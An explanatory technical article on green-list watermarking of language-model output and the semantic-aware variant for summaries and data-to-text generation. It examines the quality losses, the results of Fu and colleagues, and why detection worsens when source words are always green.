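# Semantic-aware watermarking for summaries and other text generated from a source

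## Why does a green-list watermark harm summaries and other text based on a source?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its output so that someone can later test whether a machine wrote the text. The reader should not notice it. At every word, the model slightly favours some choices over others, and a detector that can identify the favoured choices counts them. This does little harm when the model writes freely, because most sentences could continue in several ways. There is less room for choice in a summary, a translation or a sentence that turns a database record into prose, because the source fixes the names, dates and figures. If the watermark makes the right name less likely, a wrong one becomes more likely.

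Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced the green-list watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, and papers from 2026 still use it as a baseline. In *Watermarking Conditional Text Generation for AI Detection*, Fu, Xiong and Dong (2024) measured how much it harms summaries and sentences written from data records, and found the harm large. They then proposed a variant, the semantic-aware watermark, which always favours words in the source and words close to them in meaning.

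### The green list, step by step

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 of them or more. Before writing each token the model computes a score (a logit) for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The watermark steps in between the scoring and the choice:

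1. Hash the token just written, that is, run it through a fixed calculation that gives a random-looking number.
2. Use that number to seed a random number generator, and let the generator split the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a red list holding the rest.
3. Add a constant δ to the score of every green token and leave the red scores alone.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities, sample the next token, and start again with a fresh split.

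The split depends only on the previous token and the secret of the hash, so a detector can rebuild every green list without running the model at all. It walks through the text and counts green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green about γ of the time. For a text of T tokens, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\text{green count} - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds chance. With a threshold of z > 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the rate of false alarms at 3 in 100,000.

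Shorter texts need a higher share of green tokens to pass the threshold, and summaries tend to be short. In a 60-token summary with γ = 0.5, 30 green tokens would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.9, so the summary needs 46 green tokens, or 77%, to pass. A 200-token text needs 129, or about 65%. In *WaterJudge* (Molenda, Liusie and Gales, 2024), most of the watermarked summaries from BART, a small model trained to summarise news, ran to 60 to 80 tokens.

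The constant δ sets how hard the watermark pushes. Adding δ to a score multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 at δ = 2 and about 22,000 at δ = 10. In the first case a red token can still win. In the second it almost never does. Fu and colleagues call these the soft and the hard watermark. (Kirchenbauer's original hard version simply banned red tokens, but a δ of 10 comes to nearly the same thing.)

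### What happens to a name

Conditional text generation means writing text whose content is fixed by an input, such as a summary, a translation or a sentence made from a data record. Much of the output repeats the input. Fu and colleagues cite figures from Chen and colleagues (2020) for two standard collections of news articles with summaries. In CNN/DailyMail, over 80% of the tokens in a summary also occur in the article. In XSum, whose summaries paraphrase more freely, over 60% do. Because the watermark splits the vocabulary at random, regardless of the input, about half of the tokens needed for the summary will be red when they are needed if γ = 0.5.

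Suppose the next token should be part of a person's name, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, but that token is red. The remaining 0.1 is split evenly between green tokens and other red ones. With δ = 2, the green tokens' weight grows from 0.05 to 0.37, the total weight becomes 1.32, and the correct token's probability drops to 0.9/1.32, or about 0.68. With δ = 10, the green tokens' weight grows to about 1,100 and the correct token's probability falls below 0.001, so the hard watermark almost always replaces it with another token.

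Long names fare worse, because most names take several tokens and one wrong token spoils the whole name. If a name has four tokens, each with probability 0.9 and each equally likely to be green or red, the model gets the full name right 66% of the time without a watermark, about 43% at δ = 2, and about 5% at δ = 10. The δ = 2 figure somewhat overstates the harm from a soft watermark, since the later tokens of a name are usually close to certain once the first has appeared. A red token with probability 0.99 still has probability 0.96 at δ = 2, but less than 0.01 at δ = 10, so the hard watermark suppresses even near-certain tokens. The colours also don't even out within a text, because the hash depends only on the previous token. If a surname is red after its first name, it is red every time the pair comes up.

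The harm also depends on how the model picks its tokens. Some systems use greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score instead of sampling. In the example above, no green token can have a probability over 0.05, and the gap in score between 0.9 and 0.05 is about 2.9. A bonus of 2 is smaller than that gap, so the soft watermark doesn't change the choice. A bonus of 10 changes it if any green token has a probability above roughly 0.00004, and a vocabulary of 50,000 will often contain one. Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023), in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, give the same reason for the fairly mild losses they saw on short answers produced with greedy decoding.

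Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw much of this coming. Their own example is that "Obama" follows "Barack" almost without exception, yet a hard watermark may forbid it. They designed the soft version to leave such forced choices mostly alone and to collect its signal from places where many words would do. The freedom a model has at each step is its entropy, and they measure it with a quantity called spike entropy,

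$$S(p, m) = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + m\,p_k}$$

where p holds the token probabilities and m is a constant computed from γ and δ. S is smallest when a single token has all the probability. They prove a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens, and at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 it works out to 0.88 × S × T. If every token is forced, S is about 0.57 and the bound is 50% green, which is just chance. If every token is equally likely, it is 88%. On free continuations of news text they counted 159.5 green tokens per 200 on average, about 80%.

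A 60-token summary needs 77% of its tokens to be green for the watermark to be detected. Free writing slightly exceeds that threshold, but a summary made largely of forced tokens may well fall short. The obvious way to raise its green count is to raise δ, but doing so makes the summary lose names.

In an example from Fu and colleagues, the input record says that Mandy Patinkin played a character called Pool Man in the 1978 film The Big Fix. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 5, the watermarked model kept the actor's name, although its tokens were red, but changed the film's title to "The Big Polliners" and called it a television episode. Of the 30 tokens in the output, 12 had no basis in the record. The z-score was 11.82, so a detector would have flagged this text with great confidence.

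The watermark can also affect a summary's length. Molenda and colleagues noticed that the marker a model uses to end its output can land on the red list that follows a full stop. The model is then less likely to stop, and at high δ and small γ the summaries grew far too long.

### The damage Fu and colleagues measured

Most of the evidence comes from two scores, ROUGE and BLEU. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures how much the wording of a generated text overlaps with that of a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. BLEU, which comes from translation research, compares runs of up to four words. Both scores run from 0 to 100 here, and higher is better. A garbled name lowers both scores, although neither measures factual accuracy directly.

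Fu and colleagues tested summarization on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and generating sentences from data records on DART and WebNLG. The table gives their results for the ordinary green-list watermark at γ = 0.5 with BART-large and Flan-T5-base, which are both small by present standards.

| Dataset | Model | Score | No watermark | Soft (δ = 2) | Hard (δ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | BART-large | ROUGE-2 | 20.88 | 18.33 | 8.73 |
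| CNN/DailyMail | Flan-T5-base | ROUGE-2 | 19.57 | 16.29 | 5.60 |
| XSum | BART-large | ROUGE-2 | 22.15 | 16.51 | 7.15 |
| XSum | Flan-T5-base | ROUGE-2 | 16.92 | 12.58 | 4.80 |
| DART | BART-large | BLEU | 47.78 | 37.06 | 6.65 |
| DART | Flan-T5-base | BLEU | 49.55 | 39.19 | 5.35 |
| WebNLG | BART-large | BLEU | 57.18 | 44.58 | 9.25 |
| WebNLG | Flan-T5-base | BLEU | 59.77 | 45.42 | 1.80 |

The hard watermark sharply lowers the scores in every row, with the largest loss, 97%, in the last. (The paper's text attributes that figure to the smaller Flan-T5-small, but the numbers are those of Flan-T5-base in its own table.) A BLEU of 1.80 means that the output has almost nothing in common with the reference sentence. Nobody would deploy such a system, so the hard results are more useful for showing how the watermark does harm than for predicting how much harm it would do in practice.

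The soft column is the relevant one in practice, and its losses range from 12% to 26%. The size of the loss depends on the score used. For BART-large on CNN/DailyMail, the soft watermark lowers ROUGE-2 by 12% but ROUGE-1 by only 3%, from 43.80 to 42.46. Changing a single word breaks two adjacent word pairs, so scores that count longer runs of words fall faster.

Overlap with the source doesn't fully explain the soft watermark's results, however. BART-large loses 12% of its ROUGE-2 on CNN/DailyMail and 25% on XSum, even though CNN/DailyMail summaries repeat more of the article. A likely reason, though Fu and colleagues don't test it, is that a model copying whole phrases is almost certain of each next token, and a δ of 2 is too small to change its choice. XSum summaries rephrase the article, so the right word may have a probability of only 0.5 or 0.6, and the same δ can be enough to make the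 model choose another. If so, the soft watermark does the most harm where the source limits the choice of words but still leaves several options.

The effect of green-list size surprised Fu and colleagues. BART-base on DART scored 45.90 without a watermark, 37.32 at γ = 0.25, 35.99 at γ = 0.5 and 39.01 at γ = 0.75, whereas one would expect a larger green list to do less harm. A remark by Ajith and colleagues offers an explanation. The watermark changes the ranking of two tokens only if they land on different lists, which happens with probability 2γ(1 − γ), and that probability is highest at γ = 0.5. This can't be the whole explanation, because an appendix to the preprint, Fu, Xiong and Dong (2023), *Watermarking Conditional Text Generation for AI Detection*, shows Flan-T5-base on DART doing very slightly better at 0.5 than at 0.25. Still, the headline losses were probably measured close to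 the least favourable γ.

### Translation, and gentler settings

Fu and colleagues didn't test translation, and their main results don't include any δ between the extremes. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered both in *BiMark*, running the green-list watermark at γ = 0.5 on CNN/DailyMail summaries and on translation from English to Romanian. ROUGE-1 for the summaries fell from 38.32 without a watermark to 37.97 at δ = 1, 37.51 at δ = 1.5 and 36.99 at δ = 2. BLEU for the translations fell from 21.93 to 21.36, 20.67 and 19.63 at the same settings. At δ = 2 the summaries lost 3.5%, close to the 3% that Fu and colleagues found with the same measure, and the translations lost 10.5%.

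*MC$^2$Mark* (2026) reports similar losses for MPAC, a green-list watermark that also carries a hidden message. At δ = 1.5, MPAC lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.5% on summaries and BLEU by 5.8% on translation, close to the 2.1% and 5.7% that Feng and colleagues reported at the same δ.

Feng and colleagues also tested five unbiased watermarks. An unbiased watermark gives each token exactly the model's probability when averaged over all the secret keys a provider might draw. The green list is biased because, in the earlier example, the name's token falls from 0.9 to 0.68 when red and rises to only 0.94 when green, for an average of 0.81. On average, it shifts probability from tokens the model is sure of to tokens the model had nearly ruled out. The unbiased watermarks scored close to unwatermarked text. SynthID, Google DeepMind's method, matched the unwatermarked ROUGE-1 of 38.32 and reached a BLEU of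 22.11, while the weakest of the five lost 0.23 points of ROUGE-1 and 0.44 of BLEU. However, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* that unbiased watermarks also introduce factual errors, even when the fact is in the model's context.

Ajith and colleagues took more care than most to test the green list fairly. For three models of about 7 billion parameters, they fixed how detectable the watermark had to be, then searched for the γ and δ that reached that level with the least harm to fluency. The chosen γ was 0.1 or 0.25. The 5–15% losses in "long-form generation" that they report in their summary were measured on two translation tasks, and the upper end of that range comes from a related method called SIR. With the plain green list at moderate strength, LLaMA-7B lost 7% to 8% of its BLEU score, while OPT-6.8B and Mistral-7B lost 2% to 4%. At their heavy setting,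 strong enough to catch 95% of 50-token texts with 1% false alarms, LLaMA-7B lost 17% on French and 24% on German, and Mistral-7B lost 7% to 8%.

The watermark seems to harm better models less, and results on summaries support this. Molenda and colleagues asked a separate language model to choose the better of two summaries from the same system, one with the watermark and one without. A score of 0.5 means that the watermark did no visible harm. At the most extreme settings in their main comparison, BART fell to 0.28, but Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, fell only to 0.44. BART's summary of one sports report, at γ = 0.1 and δ = 8, changed the name of the snooker player Kyren Wilson to "KYRN WEIRD". At the same setting, Zephyr got his name and the score of the match right. BART's summary at γ = 0.7 and δ = 6 is in some ways more troubling, because it reads well but moves the match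 from the World Championship to the "World Cup".

The same study gives a reason for caution about every ROUGE and BLEU figure above. When Molenda and colleagues redrew their comparisons with those scores, the trade-off between quality and detection was barely visible, and ROUGE seemed to track the length of the summaries more than their quality. The judge model's verdicts, by contrast, agreed almost perfectly with UniEval, a scorer built to match human ratings of summaries. A small drop in ROUGE may therefore accompany a larger drop in quality that a reader would notice.

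Across these studies, the harm depends strongly on δ and on the task. A small δ can limit the harm, but it also makes the watermark harder to detect. In *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) tuned the green-list watermark on a small sample before the full test, and the settings they chose barely affected quality. On XSum summaries by Llama-2-7B-Chat, ROUGE-L, a variant that scores the longest shared sequence of words, fell from 20.5 to 20.1. A standard quality score for German–English translation did not change. But the detector caught only 30% of the watermarked summaries and 37% of the translated sentences. Longer passages helped only somewhat. On translations of eight to ten sentences, the AUC (the chance that the detector scores a random watermarked text above a random unwatermarked one)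 was 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. The same watermark reached 0.99 when a model was free to continue a news story in any way.

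## How does the semantic-aware watermark work, and how much quality does it recover?

Lowering δ preserves the quality of a summary but makes the watermark hard to detect. Fu and colleagues kept δ the same and changed which tokens receive the bonus, so that only words unrelated to the source are split at random.

### Building the protected set

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so the watermark can use them to find near neighbours. The algorithm runs as follows:

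1. Compute the similarity between every pair of tokens and, for each token, rank the whole vocabulary from most to least similar. One such ranking serves for every text the model writes.
2. Split the source into tokens and take the top k entries from each one's ranking. Together these form the protected set, S.
3. Before writing each token, hash the previous one and seed the random number generator, as in the ordinary watermark.
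4. Put all of S on the green list. Then let the generator draw γ|V| − |S| more green tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, where |V| and |S| are the sizes of the vocabulary and the protected set. The remaining (1 − γ)|V| tokens are red.
5. Add δ to the score of every green token, choose a token as before, and go back to step 3.

The tokens in S stay green for the whole output, while the random part of the green list changes at every step. The full list still contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary.

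Fu and colleagues note in the preprint that every token is its own nearest neighbour, so k = 1 protects only the source tokens and k = 10 adds up to nine neighbours for each. On DART, the protected set is 0.04% of the vocabulary at k = 1 and 0.37% at k = 10, or about 20 and 185 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000. Fu and colleagues give these sizes only for DART and WebNLG, where the inputs are short. A news article with 250 distinct tokens could have a protected set of up to 2,500 at k = 10. A set that large fits easily in the green list at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.05, which some of their experiments use, it would fill the list, and the hash could no longer change which tokens are green.

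The released code, *semantic-watermark*, by the GitHub user FYYFU, differs from the paper's description in two ways. The paper suggests cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of two embeddings, but the code uses L2 distance, the straight-line distance between them, which also depends on their length. The paper's algorithm samples each token, but the example scripts use beam search, which keeps the four best partial outputs at each step and returns the one with the best total score. Beam search can partly work around a red list, because it can choose an earlier word that makes the next word it needs green. A system that samples may therefore lose more quality, or recover less, than the published scores suggest.

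### Why protection works

A source token is always green, so any competing token gets either the same bonus or none. The watermark can therefore raise a source token's probability relative to a competitor's, but never lower it. In the earlier example at δ = 2, a name token with a probability of 0.9 fell to 0.68 when it was red. With the semantic-aware watermark, it always rises to 0.94 if the name is in the source. The model then gets a name of four such tokens right 78% of the time, compared with 43% under the ordinary watermark and 66% with no watermark, so it copies from the source more than it would without a watermark.

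This helps when the right word is in the source, but less so when the source contains several candidates. Two players named in the same match report get the same bonus, so the watermark leaves the odds between them unchanged. It can also hurt quality when the best word is not in the source. Suppose that word has a probability of 0.6, the protected tokens have a combined probability of 0.1, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.3 evenly between green and red. If the best word is red, then at δ = 2 its probability drops to 0.23 and the combined probability of the protected tokens rises to 0.28. The model is then more likely to write a word from the source, or a neighbour of one, than the best word.

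The neighbours are meant to reduce this problem, but they are imprecise because they don't change with context. An embedding layer gives each token a single fixed vector, although Fu and colleagues call the vectors "contextualized". "Bank" therefore has the same neighbours in an article about a river as in one about interest rates.

Both effects show up in the record about Mandy Patinkin, at γ = 0.1 and δ = 5. The ordinary watermark had garbled the title of his film. With the semantic-aware watermark, the model got the actor, film, role and year right, in 22 tokens instead of 30. But the sentence awkwardly puts Patinkin "in the title The Big Fix" and adds that "the role is Pool Man". "Title" and "role" are field labels in the record, so they were always green, and a δ of 5 multiplies a green token's weight by 148. The human-written reference sentence instead uses "movie" and "actor", which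 had only about a one in ten chance of being green at any step unless they were neighbours of something in the record.

The z-score rose from 11.82, with 22 of 29 counted tokens green, to 13.75, with all 21 counted tokens green. The first token isn't counted because no token precedes it. At γ = 0.1, 13.75 is the highest score a text of that length can reach.

### How much of the loss comes back

The next table gives the main results at γ = 0.5. "Loss recovered" is the share of the ordinary watermark's drop in score that the semantic-aware watermark reverses, so 100% means the score is the same as without a watermark.

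| Dataset | Model | Score | No watermark | Semantic-aware, soft | Loss recovered | Semantic-aware, hard | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | BART-large | ROUGE-2 | 20.88 | 20.83 | 98% | 20.75 | 99% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Flan-T5-base | ROUGE-2 | 19.57 | 19.86 | 109% | 19.80 | 102% |
| XSum | BART-large | ROUGE-2 | 22.15 | 20.39 | 69% | 18.64 | 77% |
| XSum | Flan-T5-base | ROUGE-2 | 16.92 | 15.91 | 77% | 14.69 | 82% |
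| DART | BART-large | BLEU | 47.78 | 44.04 | 65% | 41.04 | 84% |
| DART | Flan-T5-base | BLEU | 49.55 | 44.18 | 48% | 35.36 | 68% |
| WebNLG | BART-large | BLEU | 57.18 | 52.50 | 63% | 48.02 | 81% |
| WebNLG | Flan-T5-base | BLEU | 59.77 | 53.27 | 55% | 40.89 | 67% |

On CNN/DailyMail, the method recovers practically all of the lost quality, even at δ = 10. On XSum, where summaries share fewer words with the article, the soft watermark still lowers ROUGE-2 by 6% to 8%. On the two data-to-text datasets, it lowers BLEU by 8% to 11%.

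Recovery is weakest on data records, even though the record holds every fact the sentence needs. This is probably because a record is mostly names and labels, while a sentence also needs verbs, articles and prepositions. A long news article contains most of the common ones, so they are in the protected set, but a record with 20 distinct tokens contains very few. At δ = 10, when a red word has almost no chance of being chosen, Flan-T5-base still loses 29% of its BLEU score on DART and 32% on WebNLG.

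Flan-T5-base scores slightly higher on CNN/DailyMail with the watermark than without it. Fu and colleagues suggest that the watermark helps the model draw on the article. In the preprint's appendix, Flan-T5-small also gains on CNN/DailyMail, from 17.35 to as much as 17.95, but on XSum it falls from 12.00 to 11.40 at best. The gains appear only where the reference summaries copy heavily, so the watermark may simply be pushing the model to copy. The differences are small, and Fu and colleagues give no margin of error.

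The paper's largest improvement, about 2,167%, comes from the hard watermark on WebNLG, where Flan-T5-base's BLEU score rose from 1.80 to 40.89. The starting score was so low that almost any readable output would have been a huge improvement. With the soft watermark, the same model on the same data improved by 17%, and the soft gains across the eight rows range from 13% to 26%. Fu and colleagues compare the 2,167% gain with an average fall of 12.6% in detection and conclude that the gain clearly outweighs the loss. But this compares the best gain with an average loss, and the soft watermark's gains look much closer in size to that loss.

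### The effect of k

A larger k protects more words, and Fu and colleagues conclude that it improves quality. The effect is largest in their test of BART-base on DART, at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. BLEU was 45.90 with no watermark and 35.99 with the ordinary watermark. With the semantic-aware watermark, it was 38.46 at k = 1, 39.29 at k = 2, 38.63 at k = 5 and 42.89 at k = 10. BLEU fell slightly between k = 2 and k = 5, and more than half of the total gain came between k = 5 and k = 10.

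They attribute this to coverage, the share of tokens in the human-written reference that also belong to the protected set. Coverage rises with k on all four datasets, but proportionally more on DART and WebNLG. Neighbours add more on those two because a source record lacks many of the words needed for its output text, while an article already contains most of the words needed for its summary.

The full results in the preprint's appendix complicate this account:

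| Dataset | Model | Score | Ordinary watermark | k = 1 | k = 10 | Change from k = 1 to k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | BART-base | BLEU | 35.99 | 38.46 | 42.89 | +11.5% |
| WebNLG | BART-base | BLEU | 43.14 | 47.48 | 51.25 | +7.9% |
| XSum | BART-base | ROUGE-2 | 14.66 | 17.53 | 17.97 | +2.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BART-base | ROUGE-2 | 16.56 | 18.81 | 19.28 | +2.5% |
| DART | Flan-T5-base | BLEU | 39.19 | 43.12 | 44.06 | +2.2% |
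| WebNLG | Flan-T5-base | BLEU | 45.42 | 51.98 | 53.27 | +2.5% |
| XSum | Flan-T5-base | ROUGE-2 | 12.58 | 15.45 | 15.89 | +2.8% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Flan-T5-base | ROUGE-2 | 16.29 | 19.80 | 19.85 | +0.3% |

Data-to-text gains much more from k than summarization does with BART, but not with Flan-T5-base, where the gains on DART and WebNLG are about the same as on XSum. Coverage alone can't explain that difference between the models, and Fu and colleagues don't discuss it.

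In most rows, k = 1 already brings most of the improvement, so the gains come more from protecting the exact words of the source than from adding their semantic neighbours. The clearest exception is BART on DART with a smaller green list. At γ = 0.25, k = 1 was no better than the ordinary watermark for BART-base (37.23 against 37.32) and slightly worse for BART-large (38.08 against 38.66), so the whole benefit came from the neighbours. The push towards field labels seen in the Patinkin sentence may be part of the reason, though nobody has tested this.

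For the main results, the paper lists k as "1/2/5/10" without specifying which value each row uses. Comparison with the appendix shows that the soft results use roughly the best k for each row. Choosing k after seeing the scores can make a method look better than it is, but the effect here is small. With k fixed at 10 throughout, the largest change in the soft column is a drop of 0.12 BLEU, for Flan-T5-base on DART.

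### What human judges preferred

Fu and colleagues also had three judges, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, each compare 100 pairs of XSum summaries generated by BART-base. One summary in each pair carried the ordinary soft watermark and the other the semantic-aware one, in random order and without labels. The judges preferred the semantic-aware version in 58%, 54% and 54% of cases, an average of 55.33%. Fu and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.0358 and say that the findings "strongly support" the method.

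The published p-value looks too low. An average of 55.33% means 166 of 300 judgements, and a simple test that treats them as independent gives about 0.037, close to the published figure. But the judgements aren't independent, because the same three people rated each of 100 pairs. If one pair contains a badly garbled summary, all three will probably reject it, so their judgements are closer to one piece of evidence than three. The judges agreed with each other 70%, 66% and 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Allowing for that much agreement raises the p-value to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

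Readers preferred the semantic-aware method only slightly, by 55 to 45. On the same dataset, its best setting gives BART-base a ROUGE-2 score 23% higher than the ordinary watermark does. If readers had seen an improvement that large, the margin would probably have been wider.

The judges' instructions also limit what the test can show. Judges saw the reference summary and were asked which output was better and more similar to it. They were told to read the article only if they couldn't decide or needed more information, so they could easily miss an invented detail. XSum's references are also a poor guide, and *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) describes them as highly unfaithful to their articles. When the study ranked summarization systems by ROUGE-L against those references, the ranking correlated negatively with human ratings of faithfulness. The correlation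 became much more positive with new references by freelance writers.

### Copied words and correct facts

The main objection to the ordinary watermark is that it leads to wrong names and invented details. Fu and colleagues give the Patinkin example but don't measure whether the semantic-aware version produces fewer of these errors. ROUGE and BLEU can't show this either. A summary can consist entirely of words from the article and still credit the goal to the wrong player, and a method that pushes the model to reuse the source's words will tend to score well whenever the reference reuses them too.

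Earlier work gives little reason to treat overlap as a substitute for accuracy. On XSum, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that ROUGE correlated very weakly with human judgements of whether a summary was faithful to the article or factually correct. The correlation was stronger for automatic tests of whether the article implied the summary. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) lists the inability to detect factual inconsistencies as a basic weakness of ROUGE, and says that BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, shares it.

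*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written hospital discharge summaries with the doctors' own for 200 admissions. The notes given to the models supported only 18.8% of the facts in the doctors' summaries. ROUGE-L and BLEU tracked agreement on the unsupported facts more closely than agreement on the supported ones. News summaries are a much milder case, but their references can also contain information that the source doesn't.

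The recovered ROUGE and BLEU points reflect some real improvement. A garbled film title lowers the scores, and the protected set makes such errors rarer because the watermark can no longer favour a nonsense token over the right one from the source. But the scores don't measure how many factual errors remain, and Ye and colleagues found that watermarked text can stay fluent while its facts change.

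It is also unclear whether these results apply to newer, larger models. BART and Flan-T5 date from before 2023, and the versions tested have well under a billion parameters. Using such models is partly a habit of the field. *WeaveMark* (2026), a newer watermark that can carry a hidden message, still uses BART-large for its summarization test. But Molenda and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model lost much less quality under the ordinary watermark than BART did, so a stronger model probably has less quality to recover. Newer models also accept much longer sources. A report with 3,000 distinct tokens could, at k = 10, produce a protected set of up to 30,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and γ = 0.5, the green list holds only 25,000, so the algorithm would need a smaller k, a larger γ or some way to choose which source words to protect.

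## Why does detection get worse when more of the text is green?

The protected set keeps the source's words available to the model and also raises the number of green tokens in the output. Fu and colleagues found that the AUC fell by about 12.6% on average, even though the average z-score rose above that of the ordinary watermark. They call this a detection paradox, since a detector counts green tokens and one would expect more of them to make the watermark easier to find.

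Detection can get worse when more of the watermarked text is green because human summaries can turn greener too. The average z-score covers only watermarked text, whereas AUC depends on how that text scores against text without the watermark, so z can go up while AUC goes down. Fu and colleagues give this explanation, noting that their green lists contain words from the source, which people also use when they summarise it.

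Their z-scores also include a penalty for length. At a fixed share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a watermark that makes a model write more would seem easier to detect. Fu and colleagues therefore adjust z by the ratio of the average watermarked length to the average unwatermarked length, but they don't give the formula. If they simply divide by the ratio, doubling the length raises z by 41% and the penalty then halves it, so z falls overall. In the Patinkin example, the ordinary watermark produced the longer text, 30 tokens against 22, so the penalty may account for some of the semantic-aware watermark's lead. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the semantic-aware version in that example also has the higher z-score without any penalty.

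According to the abstract of the first preprint, from July 2023, the method maintained detection ability. The 2024 abstract says that it "maintains detection ability with higher z-scores but lower AUC scores". This is more informative but still generous, since AUC measures how well a detector can tell watermarked text from unwatermarked text. *Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, a 2024 survey by Ren, Xu and colleagues, says that the method raises the share of green tokens in watermarked text and so improves detection. The method does raise that share, and under the ordinary watermark this would improve detection.

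### Human summaries turn green too

The z-test assumes that human writers don't know how the vocabulary is split, so the green share of their text should be close to γ. *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption in its account of the green-list watermark. The assumption is reasonable under the ordinary watermark. Under the semantic-aware one, a writer still doesn't know the random part of the split, but anyone who has read the source knows many of the words in the protected set, S.

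An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a 60-token summary, with γ = 0.5, has 80% of its tokens (48) in S, whether a person or the model wrote it. Suppose also that the watermark turns 80% of the model's other tokens green, which is about the rate Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw in free writing and is therefore optimistic for a summary. The ordinary watermark has no protected set, so the same 80% applies to all 60 tokens.

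| What the detector counts | Green tokens, machine | z, machine | Green tokens, human | z, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark, all 60 tokens | 48 | 4.6 | 30 | 0 |
| Semantic-aware watermark, all 60 tokens | 57.6 | 7.1 | 54 | 6.2 |
| Semantic-aware watermark, only the 12 tokens outside S | 9.6 | 2.1 | 6 | 0 |

With the semantic-aware watermark, the machine's z-score rises from 4.6 to 7.1, but the human's rises from 0 to 6.2, well past the usual threshold of 4. Even if the hash made all 12 of the human's unprotected tokens red, the 48 protected ones would still give a z-score of 4.6. The test should falsely flag 3 writers in 100,000, but it would flag every writer whose summary has this mix of protected and unprotected tokens.

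The same calculation works for other lengths and rates of copying. If a share s of a human text lies in S, and S is a small part of the vocabulary, the expected z-score is

$$z_{\text{human}} \approx s\sqrt{\frac{T(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}}$$

At γ = 0.5 the z-score is s√T. With s = 0.8, an average human summary crosses the threshold once it is longer than 25 tokens, and with s = 0.6 it does so at about 45. A longer human summary therefore looks more machine-written, whereas watermark tests usually become more reliable as texts get longer. A smaller γ makes the problem worse, since the z-score at γ = 0.1 is three times as high as at γ = 0.5.

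The coverage that Fu and colleagues measured is very close to s, and it rises with k. A larger k therefore protects more of the words a good summary needs and makes more of a human-written summary green by the same amount.

In the Patinkin example from Fu and colleagues, the human-written reference gives the actor, his role, the year and the film in 16 words. If each word is one token and the first is skipped, 7 of the 15 counted words (Patinkin, Pool, Man, 1978, The, Big and Fix) come straight from the source record and so would always be green. At γ = 0.1, only 1.5 green words would be expected by chance. Those 7 words alone give a z-score of 4.7, and the expected score rises to about 5.4 when the other 8 words each have a one-in-ten chance of being green. A detector with a threshold of 4 would therefore flag the human-written reference as machine-written. A much higher threshold could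 still separate it from the watermarked sentence, which scored 13.75.

Choosing that threshold is difficult because people and models don't all copy at the same rate. In the 60-token example, a human summary that takes 90% of its tokens from S has an expected z-score of 7.0, while a watermarked summary that takes only 70% from S has 6.8, so the detector ranks the human summary as more likely to be watermarked. If the share of protected tokens varies between summaries with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the AUC in this example is roughly 0.82, compared with over 0.99 for the ordinary watermark.

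A raw green count may do better than this in practice if the watermark pushes the model to copy more than people do. But then the detector is partly measuring copying, so a person who stays close to the article's wording will score like the watermarked model, and so will another company's unwatermarked model that does the same. A high z-score then doesn't show which model wrote the text, or whether a model wrote it.

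### Counting only the unprotected tokens

An obvious fix is to leave the protected tokens out of the count, because they are green whoever wrote the text and so are not evidence of a watermark. The last row of the table shows that this returns the human's score to 0, as it should, but lowers the machine's score to 2.1, because only 12 tokens are left to test.

No choice of δ can fix that, because z would be only 3.5 even if all 12 tokens were green. At the assumed rate of 80% green, a detector needs 45 unprotected tokens to reach a z-score of 4. When four in five tokens are protected, that takes a summary of about 225 tokens, and many summaries are much shorter.

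A detector could use a lower threshold instead. If it flags any summary with at least 10 of its 12 unprotected tokens green, it catches 56% of the machine's summaries and falsely flags 1.9% of human-written ones. The ordinary watermark, at a threshold of 4, would catch nearly 80% and falsely flag about 3 in 100,000. A false-alarm rate of 1.9% might be tolerable for estimating how much of a large collection a model wrote, but it is far too high for a teacher deciding about one student.

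The repair does help with ranking. It removes the noise that differences in copying between summaries add to the raw count, so in the example the AUC recovers from 0.82 to roughly 0.9, or to 0.94 if every summary has exactly 12 unprotected tokens. Both figures are still below the ordinary watermark's AUC, because the semantic-aware watermark improves quality by leaving the source's words alone, and those words then can't be used to detect it.

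### The detector needs the source document

Anyone with the secret key can test a text for the ordinary watermark without knowing the prompt. The semantic-aware green list depends on the source, so exact detection also requires the source document, the value of k and the similarity rankings that turn the source into S.

The detector also needs the source in the form the model received it. The example scripts from FYYFU cut each article off after 512 tokens, and for Flan-T5 they first add an instruction such as "summarize:" before the article. A detector that builds S from the whole article would protect words the model never received. In a chat assistant, the source might be a long conversation with several attached files, which would be harder to reconstruct exactly.

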